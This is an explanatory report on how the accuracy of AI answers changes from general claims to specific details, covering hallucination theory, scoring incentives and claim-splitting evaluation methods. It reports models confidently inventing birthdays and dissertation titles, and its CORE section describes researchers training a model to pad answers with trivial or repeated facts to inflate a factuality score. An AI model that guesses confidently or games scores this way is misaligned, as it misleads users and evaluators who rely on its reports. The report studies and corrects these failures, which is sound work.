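# How accuracy changes from general claims to specific details within one AI answer

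## The question and one answer taken apart

Many people now use large language models, computer programs that write text in reply to a question or instruction, as works of reference. An answer of a paragraph or more usually mixes broad statements, such as the theme of a book or the course of an event, with specific ones, such as a date, a name, a quantity or a page number. A common way to grade such an answer is to calculate the share of its statements that are true. A narrower question is whether that share falls as the statements become more specific. A related question is whether readers who judge the broad statements correct then believe the specific ones too.

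Granularity is how precisely a claim identifies a fact. "The 1960s" is coarse, "1962" is finer, and "3 May 1962" is finer still. In this report, general claims are coarse statements, such as themes, trends or broad categories, and details are fine-grained ones, such as dates, quotations or page numbers.

A short example about Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), a book on how the sciences change, shows what there is to measure. Kuhn uses "paradigm" to mean an achievement that for a time gives a scientific community its model problems and solutions, and "normal science" to mean the puzzle-solving done under a paradigm. The answer below was made up for illustration, and two of its details are deliberately wrong.

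> *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* argues that periods of normal science alternate with revolutions, in which a new paradigm replaces the old, so science does not grow only by adding new facts to old ones. The book dates from the 1960s. The University of Chicago Press published it in 1962. A second edition, with a postscript, followed in 1972. Page 150 of that edition contains the words "when paradigms change, the world itself changes with them".

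### The eight claims and their sources

A checker can't mark the Kuhn paragraph right or wrong as a whole and first has to split it into separate claims. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) defines atomic claims as short, standalone statements that each express a single piece of information. Its example, "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897", combines a nationality, a profession and a date of birth. A model's confidence may be high for her profession and low for the day. To stand alone, a claim must name the edition it refers to, because "that edition" means nothing outside the paragraph. Splitting an answer in this way is called decomposition, and a different splitter might well divide the paragraph into seven claims or ten. Here it is split into eight.

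| | Atomic claim | Type | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The book argues that normal science alternates with revolutions in which a new paradigm replaces the old | General | Yes |
| 2 | The book first appeared in the 1960s | General | Yes |
| 3 | The book first appeared in 1962 | Detail | Yes |
| 4 | The University of Chicago Press published it | Detail | Yes |
| 5 | A later edition has a postscript | General | Yes |
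| 6 | The second edition appeared in 1972 | Detail | No: 1970 |
| 7 | The book contains the words "when paradigms change, the world itself changes with them" | Detail | Yes |
| 8 | Those words are on page 150 of the second edition | Detail | No: page 111 |

The theme is well supported. *Paradigms Regained* (2012), an excerpt from the philosopher Ian Hacking's introduction to the fiftieth-anniversary edition, lays out the sequence: normal science under a paradigm, then serious anomalies, then a crisis, then a new paradigm that resolves it. The word "only" in the constructed answer matters because Hacking also points out that Kuhn saw normal science as cumulative. An answer that said Kuhn denied all accumulation would have got the theme wrong.

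According to the copyright page of the second edition, the University of Chicago published the book in 1962 and the enlarged second edition in 1970. The postscript, dated 1969, begins on page 174. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn* gives the same publication years and states that Kuhn used the postscript to clarify what he meant by a paradigm.

The quoted words open chapter X, on page 111, but Kuhn introduces them by writing that the historian of science "may be tempted to exclaim" them. Hoyningen-Huene (2022), in *Is Kuhn's "World Change Through Revolutions" Comprehensible?*, points out the "triple hesitation" in that phrase and also quotes a sentence from page 121 in which Kuhn grants that the world does not change with a change of paradigm. A quotation's wording, page and attribution are therefore separate claims, and any one of them can be wrong while the others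 are right. The constructed answer avoids an attribution error because it states only that the words appear in the book. Adding "Kuhn maintains that the world itself changes" would have introduced a doubtful ninth claim.

Page 150 is a plausible mistake because Kuhn writes there that the proponents of competing paradigms "practice their trades in different worlds". Hoyningen-Huene lists several similar sentences elsewhere in the book. A hurried checker would find something very like the quotation on page 150 and might accept the reference.

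### Levels of one fact and kinds of fact

The remark that a model "gets the gist right and the details wrong" can mean two quite different things.

The question may be about one fact stated at different levels of detail. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, observe that "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are both correct answers to the question "When was Barack Obama born?" They therefore grade a model's reply against a list of correct answers ordered from most to least specific. For Fiona Lewis's birthplace, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. Such a list is a specificity ladder, a series of versions of one claim in which each version follows from the one before it. For the publication date of Kuhn's book, the ladder is 1962, the 1960s, the twentieth century.

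Some ladders take more work to build than others. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, build ladders for dates and places. A program can derive "1879" from "14 March 1879" by rule, because the full date contains the year. A city's name doesn't reveal its region or country, so for places they looked up the containing areas in Wikidata, a public database of facts. A ladder also has a lowest useful rung. Yona and colleagues treat "Earth" as a trivial answer to the question of where Fiona Lewis was born, because anyone could give it without knowing who she is, just from the form of the question.

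On a single ladder, accuracy cannot rise as claims become more specific. A book published in 1962 was published in the 1960s, but a book published in the 1960s may have come out in 1967. So whenever a model has the year right, it also has the implied decade right, and over any collection of answers the share with the right decade is at least as high as the share with the right year (the next section gives the proof). Logic doesn't determine the size of the difference, which can be large. When Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 several times when a man named Mark Bils was born, the replies included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August, all in 1958. The year was right each time, but at most one of those dates could be right.

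Coarsening means replacing a doubtful detail with a less specific statement that is more likely to be true. How much coarsening a detail needs depends on how far off it was, as the two planted errors show. The date 1972 is wrong, but "the 1970s", one step less specific, is true. Page 150 is in chapter XII, while the quotation comes from chapter X, so replacing the page with its chapter still gives a false claim. The claim becomes true only at "somewhere in the second half of the book".

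The same remark about gist and details may instead be about different kinds of fact. The theme of Kuhn's book and the page number of a quotation are separate facts, rather than more and less detailed versions of one claim. Neither implies the other, so an answer could give page 111 correctly and get the theme wrong. This could plausibly happen with Kuhn, because his book has long been misread. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some sociologists and historians expanded Kuhn's brief mention of factors outside science into the thesis that social and political forces always decide scientific disputes. Kuhn repudiated that thesis, but a model trained on a lot of loose commentary about the book could still repeat it fluently in general terms while citing the 1970 edition correctly.

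Page numbers may well be less accurate than themes, because writers often restate the theme of a famous book but seldom mention the page on which a given sentence falls. This expectation rests on a guess about how often each fact appears in a model's training data. By the same reasoning, the year 1962 would be about as reliable as the theme, even though it is a detail, because accounts of the book nearly always give it. Only measurement can show whether accuracy rises or falls from general to specific kinds of fact.

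In the constructed answer, all three general claims are correct, as are three of the five details. This difference comes entirely from comparing different facts, with a theme, a decade and a postscript on one side and a publisher, two years, a quotation and a page on the other. It looks like an accuracy gradient, meaning a change in the share of correct claims as claims become more specific, but the table contains only one pair of claims from the same ladder, the 1960s and 1962, and both are correct. A researcher who pooled many such answers and found the same pattern would learn something about which facts models get wrong, but not whether, or by how much, the models would have done better by stating those same facts less specifically.

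### What the reader can judge

A reader without a copy of the book can probably assess the answer's theme. Hacking notes that some of Kuhn's terms have passed into colloquial English, and a person who has met the phrase "paradigm shift" will recognise the outline. The 1960s will also sound about right. But to judge the page number, the reader needs the right edition of the book. Similarly, Ellinger and Groh chose prominent people as their test subjects because such people help to separate familiarity with a person from knowledge of precise biographical details. Readers are familiar with Kuhn in much the same way, but that familiarity does not help them judge whether page 150 is correct.

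Readers who find that the claims they can check are right are likely to think better of the ones they can't. Trust carry-over is this extra belief in a detail that comes from having found other claims in the same answer to be right. Some of it is reasonable. A source that gets a book's theme right is more likely to have accurate information about the book, which makes it more likely to give the right page.

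How much trust should carry over from a checked claim to an unchecked one depends on how hard the checked claim was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all answers come from a well-informed source and half from a poorly informed one. The well-informed source gets themes right 95% of the time and page numbers 60% of the time, while the poorly informed source gets them right 50% and 10% of the time. Suppose also that, within each source, getting the theme right doesn't change the chance of getting the page number right. Before any check, the page number has a 35% chance of being right. Once the theme proves correct, the chance that the source is well informed rises from 50% to 0.475/(0.475 + 0.25), or about 66%. The chance that the page number is right then rises to about 43%, which justifies about eight percentage points of added trust.

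If the poorly informed source instead gets themes right 90% of the time, which is closer to the truth for a book as famous as Kuhn's, the same calculation gives 36%. Almost any source would get the theme right, so a correct theme is hardly any evidence about the page, and a reader who is 90% sure of page 150 is far more confident than the theme justifies. Experiments are needed to tell whether readers are really this overconfident, a question discussed in a later section.

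A wrong detail can do considerable damage when readers trust it because the rest of the answer seems sound. Goren and colleagues call a single overconfident detail in an otherwise reasonable answer a common failure in long answers, and cite the debut of Google's chatbot Bard in February 2023. A promotional answer credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, but the first such pictures were taken nearly two decades earlier. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost roughly $100 billion in market value as the mistake drew attention. The less specific statement that the telescope has taken pictures of such planets would have been true.

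### What one score conceals

Goren and colleagues measure the risk of an answer as the share of its atomic claims that lack support:

R = 1 − (1/n) × (number of correct claims)

where n is the number of claims. The constructed answer has a risk of 1 − 6/8 = 0.25, or, put the other way, an accuracy of 75%. Every claim weighs the same in this formula, whether it is a theme or a page number.

An answer that garbled Kuhn's argument and named the wrong publisher, but had the 1970 edition and page 111 right, would also score 75%, though it would suit different people. The constructed answer works well for a student who wants to know what the book is about, because its general claims score 100%. Someone copying the quotation into a footnote depends on claims 6, 7 and 8, and only the wording is correct, so the accuracy for the footnote is 33%.

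The score can also change for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge. Adding four safe statements to the paragraph (that Kuhn wrote the book, that it concerns science, that he wrote it in English, and that it appeared in the twentieth century) raises accuracy to 10 out of 12, or 83%, with both errors still in place. Coarsening the two wrong details instead, from 1972 to "the 1970s" and from page 150 to "the second half", makes all eight claims correct. That may be a better answer, since it no longer misleads anyone, but it is less informative, and the 100% score does not reflect the loss. Ellinger and Groh also criticise accuracy used alone because it can favour coarse answers and overlook the information they omit. Goren and colleagues guard against this by reporting both the risk and how much of the original information an answer retains after coarsening.

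## What to expect before measuring

The rule that accuracy can't rise towards the finer end of a specificity ladder has a short proof. Take a fine claim F and a coarse claim C that follows from it, such as a year and its decade. C is true whenever F is true, and C can also be true when F is false. If P stands for the probability that a claim is true, then

P(C) = P(F) + P(C is true and F is false)

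The last term is the share of answers that are right at the coarse level but wrong at the fine one, such as "1967" for a book published in 1962. It can't be negative, so P(C) is never lower than P(F), and it equals the drop in accuracy between the two levels.

### A date in four steps

When a claim has several levels of detail, the drops in accuracy accumulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets the decade of an event right 95% of the time. When the decade is right, it gets the year right 85% of the time. When the year is right, it gets the month right 70% of the time, and when the month is right, it gets the day right 80% of the time. The accuracy at each level is the product of the rates up to that level.

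| Level | Probability of being right, given that the level above is right | Accuracy at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Decade | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Year | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Month | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Day | 0.80 | 0.45 |

Finer steps aren't necessarily harder. Here the day is easier than the month, which could happen if a model that has the month right has usually learnt the whole date. Accuracy still falls, because every step multiplies it by a number no greater than 1. How far it falls depends on those numbers. If each step after the decade succeeded 99% of the time, accuracy would fall only from 95% to 92%.

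The inequality holds when the coarse claim is derived from the fine one and both cover the same set of facts. The first condition can fail when a model answers separate questions, for example by giving the year as 1962 and the decade as the 1950s. The second can fail when answers differ in how much detail they offer. Suppose a model gives full birth dates for 40 famous people, 36 of them correct, and only decades for 60 obscure people, 42 of them correct. The stated days are then 90% accurate and the stated decades 70%. The inequality still holds for the 40 famous people, because the decades implied by their full dates would be at least 90% accurate.

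The inequality does not apply to two claims when neither implies the other, such as a theme and a page number. But a sentence that joins them implies both, so it can't be more likely to be right than either one. If a sentence contains five independent details, each 90% likely to be right, it has a 59% chance of being entirely right. That drop comes from the number of claims rather than how specific they are, which is one reason to split an answer into separate claims before scoring it.

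### What a lucky guess contributes

A model can get a general claim right without having learnt anything about the person or event. The century of a birth is much easier to guess than the day, and a model may be able to infer someone's country from their name but have little basis for guessing the city. A correct century is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct day.

Guessing alone can make a model more accurate on general claims than on specific ones. Suppose a model has learnt the birth years of 40% of the people in a test and guesses for the rest. Of the people it guesses for, 60% were born in the twentieth century. If it always guesses that century, it is right about the century for 60% of them, while its guesses at the year are right 1% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 40% + (60% × 60%) = 76% for the century and 40% + (60% × 1%), or about 41%, for the year. The gap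 of 35 percentage points comes entirely from guessing, because the model has learnt about the same people at both levels.

A standard correction subtracts the accuracy that guessing would achieve. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, use it to compare multiple-choice tests with different numbers of options:

corrected accuracy = (raw accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

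With chance set at 60% for the century and 1% for the year, corrected accuracy is 40% at both levels, as it should be. But an open question about a date has no fixed list of options, so the tester has to decide how a guesser would choose. Ellinger and Groh's measure of how informative an answer is assumes that every day in a 1,000-year window is equally likely, which gives a guess a 1 in 10 chance of hitting the right century and a 1 in 365,000 chance of hitting the right day. Real test questions cluster in recent centuries, so a guesser can do better than 1 in 10 on the century. In the example, setting chance at 10% for the century would give a corrected accuracy of 73%, and most of the false drop in accuracy from century to year would remain.

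### Facts that appear once in the training text

Details may also be harder to learn than general claims. Kalai and Vempala (2023) distinguish systematic facts from arbitrary ones in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. A model can learn the rule behind a systematic fact, such as 572 being less than 120,523. An arbitrary fact, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, follows from no rule, so a model that was not trained on it can only guess. Birthdays are arbitrary. The outline of a well-known theory is less arbitrary because many passages about the theory support it.

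Their argument concerns base models, which have been through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text, but not through any later correction. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend it to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They define the singleton rate as the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. Suppose the data consist of ten statements about birthdays: four about Einstein's, three about Marie Curie's and one each about three little-known people. The singleton rate is 3/10, or 30%. (Three of the five people are singletons, but the rate counts statements, not people.)

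Singletons, the examples that occur only once in the training data, indicate how much the data leave out. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, their share of all examples is close to the probability that the next example will be new. So if 30% of the birthday statements in a large sample are singletons, about 30% of further birthday statements would concern people the sample doesn't cover.

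A model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies, as a forecaster's do if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance. A calibrated base model writes about the birthdays of uncovered people roughly as often as ordinary text does. Only one of 365 dates is right for each person, so nearly all of these statements are false, and the model's error rate on birthdays is at least about 30%.

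The exact result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where W is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has, N is the number of training examples and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, base models should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is an approximation for very large N. With a perfectly calibrated model, the formula guarantees an error rate of 18.0% for 100 million examples but only 7.7% for one million.

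They also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this minimum. Apart from a term that shrinks as N grows, its error rate can be as low as the singleton rate multiplied by the probability that a random guess is wrong. At a singleton rate of 20%, that gives 19.9% for the day of a birthday, 18.3% for the month and 10% for the half of the year. Coarser answers reduce the error rate much only when they leave few alternatives, because the chance baseline is then higher.

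The theorem makes strong assumptions: the training data contain no errors, each fact can be written in only one way, each correct answer is random and independent of the others, and the questions come from the same distribution as those in training. Kalai and colleagues expect real conditions to produce more errors, but they argue that such errors are not inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no such errors, though it is not a calibrated model of ordinary text.

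The theorem also doesn't rank claims by how specific they are. A famous detail, such as the year of Kuhn's book, is not a singleton because it appears many times in the training data, while a general statement about an obscure meeting may appear only in the meeting's minutes. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, contrasts "one-off details" with recurring regularities such as grammar, and its argument depends on the details being one-off.

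References to books and articles appear repeatedly in authors' CVs, institutional web pages and indexes, so Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. They suggest that when models do invent references, there are other causes, such as a model's limited capacity.

### The reward for guessing

After pretraining, developers train models further to make them more useful and truthful. Models still often supply details they are unsure of, though this training could teach them to leave those details out. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn. When they asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation, all three invented titles that suited his field, machine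 learning. ChatGPT also named the right university, Carnegie Mellon, but none of the three gave the right year.

One explanation for why models give specific details they don't know is that the usual tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If p is the probability that an answer is right, answering has an expected score of p and declining has a score of 0. A blind guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A test that accepts only a full date also gives nothing for "the 1960s", so a model has a higher expected score if it guesses a full date.

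A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above 0 only when p is greater than t. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. (Their text gives 2 for the middle case, but their formula gives 3.) The table applies these penalties to a blind guess at a birthday and to three of the accuracies from the date ladder.

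| Probability of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/365 (blind guess) | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 0.45 (day) | 0.45 | −0.10 | −1.20 | −4.50 |
| 0.81 (year) | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.24 | −0.90 |
| 0.95 (decade) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, answering always raises the expected score. With a penalty of 1, naming the day no longer raises it, and with a penalty of 9, only naming the decade does.

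Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work for a general audience, shows that this scoring can hide a large difference in error rates. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the model o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead. With one point added for each correct answer and one subtracted for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4.

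Changing the scores would not remove the problem, because a model also needs a way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which answers to withhold. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence separated right from wrong about as well as published methods do. Reducing its error rate to 5% by declining the least certain questions meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. They argue that developers are often unwilling to accept such a loss, and most of the leading models they compared seldom declined to answer. Their simulation allowed only answering or declining. Giving a less specific answer might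 preserve some of the correct information lost by declining, since a model with low confidence in the exact day of an event may still get the year right.

### How often a fact appears

The singleton argument is about facts that appear once, but accuracy also varies among facts that appear many times. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. They tested models without search or supplied documents, so the models had to answer from what they had learnt in training. On trivia questions, BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, was 25% accurate when there were about 10 such documents and above 55% accurate when there were about 10,000.

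The count is rough, since only a third of the documents in a hand-checked sample contained enough information to answer the question. Questions about rare facts might also be harder for some other reason. To test this, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a chosen set of questions. Accuracy fell considerably on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that frequency affects accuracy rather than merely correlating with it.

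*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) found the same relationship in small models whose training text is entirely public. In models with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), accuracy was more than twice as high on questions whose answers appeared in more than 50 documents as on those whose answers appeared in 1–5. A model about a quarter of that size showed no such increase and answered fewer than 2% of the questions correctly, so repetition helps only models with enough capacity to store the repeated information.

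Raw counts do not explain all of the variation. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy in one open model, Pythia-12B, rises with the frequency of both the person or thing in a question and the particular name used for it. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a small model through its training and concluded that frequency alone does not determine which facts it learns and forgets. When a fact first appears in training may also matter.

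In the largest models, the difficulty seems to have moved from storing facts to retrieving them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it, and as recalled if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, including questions that gave the answer and asked for the subject. Google's Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed. When it had to answer at once, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. That gap narrowed from about 21 percentage points to 12.5 when the model could work through intermediate steps before answering.

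This limits how far the singleton argument can explain errors in such models, at least for facts from Wikipedia, because the models had stored most of the facts they got wrong. Rarity affected recall far more than storage. However, Calderon and colleagues measured rarity by page views, and a page with few views may still have many copies in the training data.

For general and specific claims about the same fact, such as an event's year and its full date, logic and frequency in the training text both favor accuracy on the general claim. The full date can't be right unless the year is, and every sentence that gives the full date also gives the year, while many give only the year. No such rule holds across different kinds of fact, so frequency is a confounder in any comparison of names, dates, quantities and places.

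### Rival predictions

These arguments are consistent with quite different results. Accuracy might fall gradually with each added level of detail, as it does on the date ladder. Or it might stay high down to the finest level a model has learnt and then drop to chance. For example, a model that has learnt the year of an event but not the month or day might get the year right about 94% of the time, the month 8% and the day 0.3%.

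Average accuracy over many facts can fall gradually as questions get more specific, even if accuracy on each fact drops suddenly at some level of detail. Suppose that, out of 100 events, a model knows the full date of 45, only the month and year of another 12, only the year of 24, only the decade of 14 and nothing about the remaining 5. Leaving lucky guesses aside, its accuracy is 95% for decades, 81% for years, 57% for months and 45% for days, the same figures as on the date ladder. To find out whether accuracy on a single fact falls gradually or suddenly, a tester has to ask about the same event many times. If the drop is sudden, the answers will agree down to a certain level of detail and vary below it, as in the replies about Mark Bils's birth that Yona and colleagues collected.

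There may also be no general pattern across kinds of claim. If most errors depend on how often a fact appears in the training text and how hard it is to guess, a famous year will be more reliable than the theme of an obscure book, even though accuracy still can't rise as claims about the same fact become more specific. General claims and details that are equally common in the training text and equally hard to guess should then be about equally accurate. A clear gap between them would mean that specificity has its own effect.

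## Splitting an answer into claims and checking them

To look for such a gap, a tester has to split many answers into claims and check each one. Most researchers now use language models for both steps. Either step can create a false difference in accuracy between general claims and details, or hide a real one.

### From answer to score

Suppose someone asks a model about Claire Aubert, a novelist invented for this example, and it writes, "She was born in Paris on 3 May 1901, and her novels are a joy to read." A typical program checks this answer in five steps.

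1. It splits the sentence into claims, such as "She was born in Paris", "She was born on 3 May 1901" and "Her novels are a joy to read".
2. It rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, here by replacing "she" with "Claire Aubert".
3. It drops anything that nobody can check, here the opinion of her novels.
4. It searches an encyclopedia or the web for evidence about each remaining claim.
5. A verifier, which may be a person or a program, labels each claim as supported or not supported by that evidence.

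The usual score is claim precision, which is 1 minus the risk that Goren and colleagues calculate:

P = S / n

where S is the number of supported claims and n is the number of claims.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) established this way of scoring long answers in *FActScore*. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid fact-checkers to compare every claim with Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Sentences would have been too large a unit to score, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

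FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source neither contradicts nor repeats itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps these assumptions. Because every claim counts equally, the score depends on how many claims of each kind the splitter produces.

Min and colleagues also found that accuracy fell towards the end of a biography. They suggest that models learn nationality and profession well because writers mention them early and often, and that early mistakes lead to later ones. If general claims tend to come first, a tester should compare them with details from the same part of an answer.

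Biographies are an easy case because they consist mostly of checkable facts. In 2024, Wei and colleagues published LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, and SAFE, a program that checks the answers with Google searches. SAFE also rewrites vague references and drops claims it judges irrelevant. Since precision alone favors short, cautious answers, SAFE combines it with a measure of recall. If K is the number of supported facts that a full answer should contain, then

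recall = min(S/K, 1)

F1 = 2 × P × recall / (P + recall)

With K set at 20, an answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 has a precision of 90% but an F1 of only 60%. An answer with 21 supported claims out of 30 has a precision of 70% and an F1 of 82%. The choice of measure can therefore change which model ranks higher. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that on LongFact, Claude-3 Haiku had the highest precision, at 92.8%, but its F1 with K at 64 was 73.5%, compared with 95.0% for GPT-4 Turbo.

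In *VERISCORE* (2024), Song, Kim and Iyyer objected that FActScore and SAFE try to check everything, including advice, jokes and opinions. Their program, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim describes a single event or state, with the times, places and other modifiers needed to identify it. VeriScore processes neighbouring sentences while extracting claims, so it does not need a separate rewriting step. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 comparisons. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs the original method with GPT-5.

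*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, which adds a test for ambiguity. Claimify first removes unverifiable content, then looks for phrases with more than one reading, such as "next year" or "the policy". If the context doesn't settle the reading, Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence. This avoids checking a claim that the answer never made, but it also discards any clear claims in the same sentence.

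Current splitters rarely misstate an answer. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 extracted claims and found one that misrepresented its source and 13 that made no sense without the surrounding text. The harder problem is that a splitter can divide the same answer into claims in many different ways, all faithful to the original.

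### One claim or five

Suppose Claire Aubert was born in Paris on 8 May 1901, so the answer has only the day wrong. Its precision then depends on how it is split into claims.

| Split | Claims | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Born in Paris on 3 May 1901 | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| By fact | Born in Paris; born on 3 May 1901 | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| By level of detail | Was born; born in Paris; born in 1901; born in May 1901; born on 3 May 1901 | 4 of 5 | 80% |

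Splitting an answer into claims has no obvious stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which divides naturally into a claim about each state but could be split further, down to "California exists". People and programs also stop at different points. When Min and colleagues had annotators revise a language model's splits, the annotators divided claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

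Splitting an answer into small claims tends to produce some very general ones too. From one sentence about Napoleon's house on Saint Helena, SAFE extracted the claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Each claim follows from the one after it. Song and colleagues also found "3.2 is a number" among SAFE's claims. The instructions that Goren and colleagues give their splitter include an example with the claims that an actress "has received several accolades", has received a Golden Globe, and has received two Emmys. The first claim follows from the other two.

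By-products of splitting can make general claims look more accurate than details. Suppose each of 100 answers contains one general claim and one detail, and 80% of each kind are correct. If the splitter adds a true general claim, such as "Claire Aubert was born", to every answer, 180 of the 200 general claims are correct. General claims now score 90% and details still score 80%, although the answers have not changed.

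Implied claims have a similar effect. "Born in 1901" can't be less accurate than the full date it came from, for the reason given in the previous section. If a tester counts it as a general claim, that built-in advantage skews a comparison that was meant to be between different facts. When the full date is right, the tester also counts the same knowledge two or three times.

Splitting too little causes other errors. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) discusses the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments". VeriScore keeps this as one claim, so a wrong year would make all of it wrong. As the previous section explained, claims that combine several details score lower simply because more can go wrong in them. A tester could mistake this for an effect of specificity. Too little splitting can also hide a change in accuracy between general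 and specific details. If "Claire Aubert was a French novelist born in 1902" stays whole, her profession and her birth year get the same label.

TriQua, Liu and colleagues' program, separates a core fact from its qualifiers. In the French sentence, the core is that France has a population of 64.5 million, and the qualifiers are the year and the exclusion of overseas departments. The verifier marks which parts are wrong, and each part counts once toward the score, even if several claims repeat it. On 157 biographies by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by an average of 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the model that ran it. Treating each core and its qualifiers as a single claim increased the average difference to between 9.2 and 10.1 points.

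That is good evidence for scoring the parts separately, at least in biographies. But a core fact isn't always a general claim. The core of the French example contains a precise number, so a tester would still need to rate how specific each part is.

Splitting doesn't always improve the verdicts. When Liu and colleagues gave verifiers short claims together with the relevant evidence, checking each claim whole scored slightly higher than TriQua with one model (an F1 of 86.2% against 85.9%) and clearly higher with another (87.6% against 83.5%). A split claim fails if the verifier rejects any part of it, so each extra part adds a chance of a mistaken rejection. *ElementCheck* (2026) is designed to avoid such problems by checking the elements of a sentence without first turning them all into separate claims.

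For measuring a gradient, splitting answers consistently matters more than exactly where the splitting stops. One option is a splitter that follows fixed rules. The program used for *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), a collection of labelled answers in four languages, splits text at punctuation marks and common words such as "the" and "of". It always divides an answer the same way, although many of the pieces make no sense alone. Another option is to extract only the most specific version of each fact and derive the more general versions by rule, keeping these derived versions separate from the general claims the model itself made.

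### Padding an answer with safe claims

By-products can raise a model's score by accident, but people can also train a model to raise it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden consisting of "Biden is a human" repeated ten times would have perfect precision. They trained an open model, Mistral-7B, to write biographies full of trivial facts, and separately trained it to repeat and rephrase easy facts. Both kinds of biography scored far higher than the model's ordinary ones.

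| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |

Core, their remedy, selects which claims to check after an answer has been split. No selected claim may imply another, and at least a set share of them must follow from the original text. Among the sets that meet these conditions, Core takes the one with the greatest total weight. The weight of a claim is

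weight = −log P(claim, given what is trivially true)

where the trivial truths about a person might be that he or she exists, breathes and is famous. A claim that is 90% likely on that basis has a weight of 0.1 (using natural logarithms), while one that is 1% likely has a weight of 4.6. A further rule excludes claims that follow from the trivial truths.

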